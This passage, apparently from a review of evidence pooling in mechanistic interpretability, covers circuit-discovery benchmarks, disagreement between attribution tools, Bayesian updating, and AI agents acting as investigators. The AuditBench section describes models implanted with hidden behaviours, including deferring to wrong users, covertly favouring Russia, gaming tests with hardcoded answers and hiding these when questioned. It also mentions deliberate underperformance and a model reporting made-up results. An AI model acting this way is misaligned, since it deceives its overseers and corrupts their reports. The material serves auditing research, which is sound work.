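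The competition entries covered two tasks. In the name task, a sentence mentions two people and the model must identify which one receives something. In the colour task, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The table below gives CPR on the private test, whose questions the entrants could not see.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Average |
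|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single baseline (input-based variant) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Mean of the three attribution variants | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Warm-started edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Mean of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three variants improved both name results but lowered the multiple-choice score from 1.15 to 0.79, leaving the overall average unchanged. Adding edge pruning to the mean raised the overall average to 1.83. Combining methods did not improve CMD, which averaged 0.03 for both the baseline and the mean of all four, and 0.04 for the other two combinations.

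### Variety or strength

These results may mean that the variety of methods matters more than their number. Combining three versions of one technique gave no improvement on average, but adding a different technique then helped. This interpretation would fit the earlier finding that several sources with correlated errors provide only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent ones, but the experiment can't establish it.

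Edge pruning, the method that added variety, was also the strongest of the four. On its own it scored 1.75, which accounts for 0.16 of the 0.24 gain over the baseline. Mondorf and colleagues had also tuned its settings on validation data to maximise CPR minus CMD. To separate the effect of variety from that of strength, they would have needed to add an equally strong method of the same kind as the first three, or a weak method of a different kind.

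They did try one weaker and very different method, information flow routes, which measures the similarity between one component's output and the next one's input. The results were clearly worse than the baseline, and they left it out. Variety alone was evidently not enough. Edge pruning is less different than it looks, because it started from one of the variants' scores and, for both Qwen results, also reused their signs.

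On each private-test task, the mean of all four scores did about as well as the better of edge pruning and the three-variant mean. It matched the three-variant mean on the names task with Qwen and slightly beat edge pruning on the other two tasks. Averaging may have protected the team from choosing the worse option for a given task.

The multiple-choice result also comes from only 50 questions. On a public test of the same size, the three-variant mean and edge pruning both scored 0.99, and the three-variant mean had a slightly higher average over all tasks (1.63 against 1.61). The mean of all four still led with 1.76, so its lead looks more reliable than the ranking of the other combinations. However, Mondorf and colleagues warn that they couldn't exactly reproduce the baselines on the public test.

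*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the three variants separately. On multiple choice, they scored 0.85, 1.16 and 0.77. Averaging the three methods gave a score of 0.79, worse than two of them alone, so averaging doesn't always cancel errors. On names with Qwen, plain edge attribution patching scored only 0.26 and the other two scored 1.63 each, yet averaging all three gave 1.88, so adding a poor method doesn't always hurt.

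Averaging works best on errors that vary from one estimate to the next. All three attribution variants approximate the effect of patching one connection at a time, so they probably share the errors of that approach. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in GPT-2's name task, where backup attention heads take over when researchers disable the main ones. Patching each group separately gave the backups an effect of 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. When the experimenters prevented other components from compensating, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. Averaging more methods that patch one component at a time would not correct the original ranking.

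### Putting scores on one scale

Averaging raw scores makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Suppose a pruning method gives three components scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, while a patching method measures effects of 0.5, 0.4 and 4.0. The raw averages are 0.7, 0.6 and 2.1, so the third component has the highest average because the patching scores cover a wider range. If the investigator averages ranks instead, the first component has the best average rank. But the ranks don't show that patching measured an effect eight times as large for the third component as for the first.

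Mondorf and colleagues assumed the three attribution variants were comparable because all three estimate the same effect. Edge pruning was harder to include because its scores have no sign, so they do not show whether a connection helps or hinders the correct answer. For the warm start, the team ranked the absolute attribution scores within each layer and converted the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each connection. After training, they restored the signs, either from the original scores or from a gradient showing whether each connection helped.

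Information flow routes gives the connections entering a component scores that always add up to 1, so the team also rescaled the other methods' scores in the same way. This makes connections comparable within one component but hides whether that component matters at all. Mondorf and colleagues call their equal weighting naive and suggest that weights adapted to each method might do better.

For a claim such as H, likelihood ratios measured on test models already provide a common scale. Circuit researchers can seldom measure these ratios, because they rarely know which connections belong to a circuit.

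### What the benchmark rewards

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit part of the competition. Arad and colleagues conclude that combining methods and filtering out unstable connections both helped, but that no method was clearly best, because the best method depended on the metric. Mondorf and colleagues' mean of all four had the strongest CPR scores, while another team did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues did not compare how much compute the methods used.

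In their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) combined repeated runs of one method instead of several methods. They computed attribution scores on ten resampled sets of prompts and found that 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on the names task, and 6.5% in Qwen on the multiple-choice task, changed sign between samples. Keeping only connections with a consistent sign raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, but it made CMD much worse in some of them, from 0.03 to 0.28 for Qwen on names. Averaging is well suited to this kind of sampling noise, but whether the sign filter helps can depend on the metric.

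The two metrics are even computed on different circuits. CMD, the area between the curve and 1, can't be smaller than CPR minus 1 for the same circuits, so a single set of circuits could not have a CPR of 1.59 and a CMD of 0.03. Nikankin and colleagues explain that the benchmark ranks connections by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD. The CPR circuits therefore favour connections that help the correct answer, and can outperform the full model.

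A high CPR is therefore weak evidence that a circuit closely matches the model. The mean of all four scored 2.43 on GPT-2, and at least 1.43 of that comes from overshooting f = 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer.

A single trained method has since overtaken the averages on CPR. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains one ranking of components to preserve the model's answers at many circuit sizes at once. The method averages 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of its CPR lead over their own method came from overshoot. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for counting performance above 1 and for giving most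 of its weight to large circuits.

Researchers need a model whose circuit they know to test whether averaging finds the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained one for the name task and measured each method's AUC (0.5 is chance) for separating the true connections from the rest. The three attribution variants scored 0.73, 0.71 and 0.81. The input-based variant, which scored highest on CPR, had the lowest AUC of the three. The published competition results don't include scores on this model for any of Mondorf and colleagues' averages.

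## When tools disagree or several explanations fit

Averaging a high score with a low one gives a middling score and hides the disagreement. Likelihood ratios handle disagreement better, but they lump all its possible causes together. In the running example, suppose the probe recovers the opinion and attribution is high, but tracing finds no path. With the overlap assumed earlier, the probability of H is 0.51, whatever made the tools disagree. An investigator who finds the cause can usually get a more informative probability, as when the test for a gradient artefact moved the probability to 0.27 or 0.95.

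When two tools disagree, they may have tested different claims, their settings may have produced the difference, one tool may be wrong, or both findings may be right. Checking these possibilities in that order saves work, because comparing claims takes only careful reading and comparing settings takes some reruns, while the last two usually require new experiments.

### Different claims

Suppose the attribution method explained the logit of the user's answer, while the circuit tracer explained the difference between that logit and the correct answer's. If the opinion raises both logits equally, it will get a high attribution score, but the tracer will find no path. Both results are correct, but only the tracing result bears on H, because an equal increase doesn't change which logit is higher.

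*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a protocol for handling disagreements between attribution methods. The investigator checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, then compares their baselines and their rules for filling in missing inputs. The investigator then compares each method with a slower, more accurate run to measure its approximation error. A disagreement counts as real only if it remains after these checks. Many probably wouldn't remain, given that earlier measurements cited in the paper found median rank correlations below 0.5 between supposedly interchangeable methods.

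A harder case is when two claims sound almost identical, such as that a feature responds to only one concept and that it controls only that concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that respond to only one concept also control only that concept. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied sparse autoencoders on two small language models. The concepts were well separated on correlational measures. Most features responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

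The team then steered the models by setting one feature to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the last layer measured how much each concept changed. Selectivity was the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve conditions. A score of 0.3 means the side effects together were more than three times the intended effect. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interact, but each still affected several concepts.

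A feature can respond only to the user's opinion and still change the model's tone when steered. The two experiments may also have examined different features. Mueller and colleagues chose features to steer by gradient attribution, because earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept often differ from those that control the output. The size of the side effects is less certain, because the features were steered to five times their natural maximum, which is extreme, and the sentences came from a simple grammar.

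### Different settings

Two versions of the same experiment can give conflicting results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that influence how a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. Their values hardly vary between questions, so zeroing removes a nearly constant signal that the answer relies on, while swapping leaves it in place. Someone who tried only zeroing could wrongly conclude that these neurons store facts about particular capitals, such as Paris.

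Circuits depend on many more choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. They varied how they resampled prompts, combined scores across prompts, intervened on connections, estimated effects and pruned the result. Across 330 circuits, 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 70% of the circuits.

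The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For GPT-2's name task, resampling the prompts gave circuits with an average index of 0.67, and rephrasing them gave 0.89. Changing the method could alter the circuits far more. The error in the next table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

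| Method, name task in GPT-2 small | Connections | Overlap with median circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 20 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| The same, replacing activations with their average at each position | 21 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 19 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Plain edge attribution patching | 12 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

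The circuits in the first and last rows share only one connection but reproduce the model about equally well, so we can't choose between them by their error.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly, it varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Fast gradient estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the data. GPT-2's name circuit would fail that test. Its circuit for matching verbs to subjects would pass with an index of 1.00, but it has only one connection.

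The choice of settings can also reverse the conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) combined seven kinds of choice on the name task into 15,840 specifications, all built from published options, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was. In the most common statement (41%), the early layers contributed most, and in the next most common (28%), the late layers did.

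Two randomly chosen specifications led to different statements 73% of the time. Using the same evaluation metric for both, the most influential choice, lowered this only to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, against 38% for random circuits, so the circuits carry a little information about location. These percentages depend on the mix of specifications, and one metric accounted for about half of the usable circuits because the others usually produced none.

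The unit of analysis matters too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits for six tasks in five models, using either whole components (attention heads and feedforward blocks) or single neurons. A circuit is consistent if it uses mostly the same parts from one example to the next, and specific if it matters more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do.

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
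|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples (median) | 89% | 78% | 4% | 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. The component circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while those that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method affected the circuit more than changing the task did. When two tools disagree about which components matter, the disagreement may therefore come mostly from differences between their methods.

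When two tools disagree about H, the investigator can rerun both with the same prompts, the same measure of output and the same replacement activations. If they still disagree, a result across a range of reasonable settings, such as "a path appears in at least 15 of 20 settings", is a better finding than the result of any single run. The investigator then measures the hit and false-alarm rates of this whole procedure on test models.

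It's important to choose the range of settings in advance. Suppose an investigator tries up to five tracer settings, stopping when one finds a path. If errors are independent across settings and occur at tracing's usual rates, the investigator finds a path with probability 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 when H is true and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 when H is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, even though the final graph looks as convincing as one found on the first try.

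### An error in one tool

If the tools still disagree under matched settings, one of them may be wrong. When one tool only approximates the other, it is easy to tell which, because the direct measurement should take precedence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared activation patching with attribution patching, its faster gradient-based estimate, in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946, but this did not guarantee that the estimate would be accurate in the other model, π0.5. There, changes to directions in the instruction had a negative effect under activation patching, while attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested.

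Direct measurements can also be wrong about a component's role, as with the backup heads in GPT-2's name task. A null result therefore needs a positive control, a case where there is something to find. For H, the investigator can take similar prompts where deleting the opinion is known to change the answer, and check whether tracing finds a path.

Suppose that, among prompts with high attribution scores, tracing finds a path 25% of the time when the answer depends on the opinion (H) and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Finding no path then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. This lowers the probability of H only from 0.60, based on the probe and attribution, to 0.58. The tools appeared to conflict mostly because tracing rarely detects this kind of path.

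### Several explanations that are all correct

Sometimes neither side is entirely wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in networks that had learned group operations (rules for combining two elements, such as addition). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Both were partly right, but differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

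Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own criteria identify a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

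Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. An algorithm passes the test if changing an intermediate step has the same effect on the output as changing the neurons assigned to that step. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

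More data would not help here, because the explanations satisfy the criteria exactly. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, as distinct from an estimate that is unstable because it uses too few prompts. The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with hidden layers of two neurons to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

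Language models differ greatly from these toy networks, but they show some of the same behaviour. In a second experiment, Yavuz used riddles that need two steps, such as naming the villain in the film whose hero is Simba. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the question about the hero usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 riddles where this worked, two sets of neurons with no member in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

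Different circuits may also be different descriptions of one computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Connections found only with words of one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on their own range, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

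Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about the name task, because circuits from different specifications succeeded on different examples. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015. I don't think this settles the matter. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on most examples, so for them a low kappa mainly means that they made their rare mistakes on different examples. The smallest were right only about half the time, so they are a poor guide to how the model performs the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also varied only the words, while Mahale varied nearly everything except the words.

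Two explanations can also hold for different inputs. For example, a sycophantic model might copy the user's answer on hard questions and suppress its own answer on easy ones. A conflict between two tools might then disappear once the investigator analyzes the hard and easy questions separately. To handle such cases, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups examples that the model seems to process in the same way and finds a separate circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses to test.

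### Why overlapping hypotheses break the pooling rules

None of this affects the arithmetic for H itself, because H and not-H exclude each other. The problem arises when the investigator asks which mechanism is responsible. Bayes' theorem divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses, so support for one takes probability from the others. Dempster's rule also assumes that only one hypothesis is true. If two explanations are both correct, evidence for one wrongly counts against the other.

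Suppose the model can reach the answer by two routes, A and B. One tool gives 0.8 support to A, another gives 0.8 to B, and each leaves the remaining 0.2 on the whole frame. If the frame contains only "A" and "B", the product 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 counts as conflict, as in Zadeh's example. After rescaling, each route has a belief of 0.16/0.36 = 0.44. A Bayesian who starts with equal odds and sees a likelihood ratio of 4 for A and then 4 for B ends up back at 0.5, so two good findings seem to cancel out.

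If the frame instead contains "A only", "B only" and "both", the first tool supports {A only, both} and the second supports {B only, both}. The 0.64 now falls on "both" instead of counting as conflict, and the belief that A operates is 0.8, as is the belief that B operates. The findings are unchanged. They appeared to contradict each other because the original frame omitted "both", the most likely answer.

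### Rewriting the list of hypotheses

It is often better to define hypotheses by the predictions on which they differ, because listing every combination soon becomes unmanageable. Here the investigator could ask whether blocking A alone changes the answer, and whether blocking B alone does. Exactly one of the four possible pairs of results must be true. If neither block alone changes the answer but blocking both does, each route can substitute for the other.

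This approach also shows when a dispute can't be tested. If two XOR algorithms predict the same result for every planned intervention, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so the investigator should report their combined probability. However, a set of predictions may answer a narrower question than the one people wanted to ask. Knowing the effect of blocking a route is enough to control the model, but it doesn't fully explain the computation.

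Another remedy is to group explanations that describe the same mechanism, which has to be done before assigning priors. If 85 circuits implement one mechanism, one circuit implements its rival, and all 86 get equal priors, the first mechanism starts with a probability of 85/86, or about 0.99, merely because more circuits implement it.

Deciding which explanations belong together is harder. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Their method estimates whether two models share an interpretation from the similarity of the models' internal representations, without requiring anyone to state the interpretation. For circuits within one model, a more practical option is a transfer test like that of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who ran each circuit on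 the inputs used to find the others. As a control, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. Their tests detected this difference, so the good transfer they found between common and rare words probably wasn't just because the tests missed real differences.

Grouping and careful definitions can't supply a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Even for XOR, they listed 56 equivalent formulas and tried two in their first example. A list of candidate mechanisms for a language model therefore needs a "none of these" entry, which is a Bayesian counterpart to Smets's open world.

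Suppose an investigator considers only copying and suppression, each with a prior of 0.5, and gets a patching result that has a probability of 0.10 under copying and 0.01 under suppression. The probability of copying rises to 0.10/0.11 = 0.91, although neither mechanism made the result likely. Suppose the investigator instead gives "none of these" a prior of 0.2 and each named mechanism 0.4, and the result has a probability of 0.3 under "none of these". Multiplying each prior by the probability of the result gives 0.040 for copying, 0.004 for suppression and 0.060 for "none of these", so the probability of copying is only 0.040/0.104 = 0.38. The next table continues the calculation for further results with the same probabilities, assuming they are conditionally independent.

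| Results so far | Copying, with two hypotheses | Copying, with "none of these" added | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

After three results, the same evidence makes copying either almost certain or rather unlikely, depending on which explanations are listed. Copying is favored over suppression by 1,000 to 1 in both columns, so the short list compares its two members correctly. The mistake is to treat that comparison as the probability that copying is true, and collecting more evidence only increases the false confidence.

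The 0.3 is the weak point because "none of these" makes no definite prediction. If it were 0.1, the probability of copying after three results would be 0.67. Investigators can estimate the figure by counting how often the result appears in test models with many different planted mechanisms, excluding mechanisms already on the list. The same models can help with the prior if investigators record how often their lists missed the true mechanism. Without such data, it's reasonable to try several values and report the range. If a result is improbable under every named mechanism, that is a good reason to look for new mechanisms before combining more evidence.

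## How human and AI investigators pool findings

Few investigators calculate any of this. A person or an AI agent usually picks a tool, reads its output, thinks of an explanation, tests it with another tool or some new prompts, and eventually writes a report. Investigators weigh the evidence informally as they go, and an early finding can determine which tool they use next and which explanations they consider at all.

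Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that follows these steps explicitly. It receives a known circuit and works out what each component does, starting from attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts. In each round, it reviews the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses to explain them, and chooses its next experiments, giving a reason for each. It can also write its own prompts, for instance to test whether an attention head that responds to "gave a drink to" also responds to "talked to". It took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, then submitted a written description with a summary of the main evidence.

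### Adding one tool to a conversation

*AuditBench*, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, provides better evidence on how well agents do this, because the right answers are known. It implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four models for each. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The models were then trained not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

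The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and change the target's standing instructions. Twelve of the 13 configurations gave it one additional tool, and the other gave it none. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The team ran each configuration 16 times on every target.

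| Added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes many varied prompts and the agent gets all the results at once. The test conversations came from Petri, an automated auditing program. Honesty steering adds a vector to the target's activations to push it towards honest answers, whereas the three best tools don't use the model's internals.

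Each configuration added only one tool, so these results show how well an agent combines that tool's output with what it learns by chatting, not how well it pools several tools. The agent often combined the two badly. With Petri's summaries, it found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found a bias about animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

The scoring counts right guesses and ignores wrong ones, so an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. If each successful run contains only one right guess, a randomly chosen guess is right about 6% of the time, even with the best tool. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks that Llama had before the extra training, but such a report is still closer to a list of leads than to a finding.

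### Why good tools often failed to help

Agents often ignored a useful tool or used it badly. Agents given plain text completion never called it in two thirds of runs. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models. Agents given prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have used anyway.

Noisy tools also drew agents away from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering made targets produce false confessions, which the agents then investigated.

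Agents could fail to think of the right hypothesis even when they had good evidence. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. Better pooling of evidence would not have helped in these cases, because the agents never proposed the right hypothesis.

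In the best case for sparse autoencoders, the target was biased against regulating AI. It had learned this bias from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The agent detected the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The agent thus took a hypothesis from the autoencoder and tested it in conversation, much as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends for probes. But the team picked this example from 672 pairings of a target with an added tool, and autoencoders helped little overall.

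The results also depended heavily on how the team trained the target. Across all configurations, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confessing, and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the tougher training. Tools that use a model's internals raised success on the first of these groups from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by almost four points on both groups with the tougher training. An investigator who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell from these averages whether such a tool is likely to help.

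*AuditBench* mentions two similar games played by human teams. In one, from 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Such games are hard to repeat because the players learn the answer at the end.

### How language models update their beliefs

An agent that reads every result correctly still has to change its confidence by the right amount. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by running code, and looks for results that greatly change a language model's beliefs. To measure a belief, the system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them.

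In a check they added in February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan. Its initial belief was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief dropped to 0.51, as if it had never had a prior. Their system instead combines the two rounds of answers with an explicit formula:

belief = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

where n is the number of answers in each round, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of "true" answers before and after the evidence. This gave 0.74.

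Answers other than 0.74 are also reasonable. The formula weights both rounds equally, so its result is close to the average of 0.96 and 0.51, and the system now lets users choose another weight. If the fifty facts really cancel out, their joint likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 0.96. But if health strongly predicts lifespan, such an even split might be surprising, and then the belief should fall. Ignoring the prior is a mistake in either case. In the running example, the three findings have a joint ratio of 7.2 after accounting for the overlap between attribution and tracing. An agent that forgot the prior of 0.2 and started from even odds would put H at 0.88 instead of 0.64.

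This check used a single hypothesis, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran a much larger test in which models classified invented proteins. They gave each model a prior over eight classes, the exact probabilities governing the experiments, and the results so far. Models that answered without reasoning first gave probabilities far from the correct ones. When these models also chose the experiments, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's.

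With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the ideal agent.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film getting a rating above various thresholds. When they asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers broke basic rules of probability, for almost every combination of model and rule. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when they asked within one conversation. A laboratory that assigns a separate agent to each interpretability tool should therefore not expect the agents' probabilities to be consistent with each other.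 It would do better to pass the findings themselves to one agent that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, as Filbry and colleagues suggest.

Models seem to do worse when they have to judge for themselves how much a result means. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models overreacted to new data. The test assumes that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its next update, because if it could, it would already have moved that way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' updates during games with those Bayes' theorem requires. The correlation between the two fell as the games went on. For beliefs measured inside the model, it dropped below half its initial value by the tenth round of simple games and by the third turn of more complex ones.

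The protein test supplied the probability of every result under every hypothesis. Interpretability researchers don't have these probabilities. Current models with access to code can probably do the pooling arithmetic in this reference, but none of these tests is evidence that they can guess a tool's false-alarm rate or how often two tools fail together, so investigators still have to measure both.

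### Choosing the next tool

A good choice of tool can save several poor ones. The standard measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which a result will reduce uncertainty. For a claim with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The investigator calculates the entropy after each possible result, averages these values weighted by each result's probability, and subtracts the average from the current entropy.

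Suppose the probe and attribution have both reported a finding, so H has a probability of 0.60 and an entropy of 0.673 nats. The investigator could now either run circuit tracing or check for the gradient artefact with the earlier test, which is right 90% of the time. The last row of the table adds an imaginary tracer with the same hit and false-alarm rates as circuit tracing but no errors in common with attribution.

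| Next step | Probability of H after each result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | 0.64 (path) or 0.51 (no path) | 0.008 nats |
| Test for the gradient artefact | 0.37 (artefact) or 0.72 (none) | 0.059 nats |
| Tracing with independent errors | 0.82 (path) or 0.43 (no path) | 0.082 nats |

The artefact test is worth more than seven times as much as the trace, although it doesn't address H directly. Overlapping errors reduce the trace's value by about nine tenths.

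*From Answers to Policies* (2026) defines the value of a test as its information gain minus a constant times its cost, where the constant sets how much information is worth. It also distinguishes information from usefulness for a decision, since a result can rule out mechanisms without changing what anyone should do. For example, if the investigator will act only when H reaches 0.75, neither the trace nor the artefact test can lead to action alone, but the two together can, because finding a path and no sign of an artefact brings H to 0.89.

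With several mechanisms to tell apart, there is a simpler score. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, chooses the experiment on which the remaining mechanisms disagree most, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If mechanism h has probability p(h) and predicts a result m(h), the score is the variance of the predictions:

score = Σ p(h) × (m(h) − average prediction)²

Suppose copying has a probability of 0.5, suppression 0.4 and misreading 0.1. In one patching experiment, copying predicts a recovery of 0.8 and the other two predict 0.2. In another, copying and suppression both predict 0.8 and misreading predicts 0. The second experiment has the larger gap between predictions, but it only separates misreading from the other two, and misreading is already unlikely. Each experiment's score is the variance of its predictions, weighted by these probabilities. The first scores 0.090 and the second 0.058,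 so the investigator should run the first. Guo proves that if all results are equally noisy and the noise follows a bell curve, this score ranks experiments in the same order as a criterion from 1967. When the predictions are close together, the ranking also matches that of expected information gain.

Guo compared the score with other rules on simulated problems that had five mechanisms and ten possible experiments, of which the investigator could run four. One of these rules picks the experiment that best separates the prediction of the currently favoured mechanism from the average prediction of its competitors. This rule can miss a useful experiment when one competitor predicts a higher result than the favourite and another predicts a lower one, because their average may match the favourite's prediction.

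| How often each rule found the true mechanism | Accurate predictions | Moderate errors in predictions | Large errors in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.9% | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| Favourite against the average of the rest | 99.7% | 91.1% | 63.8% |
| Expected information gain | 100% | 94.1% | 64.6% |
| Variance of predictions | 100% | 94.3% | 65.4% |

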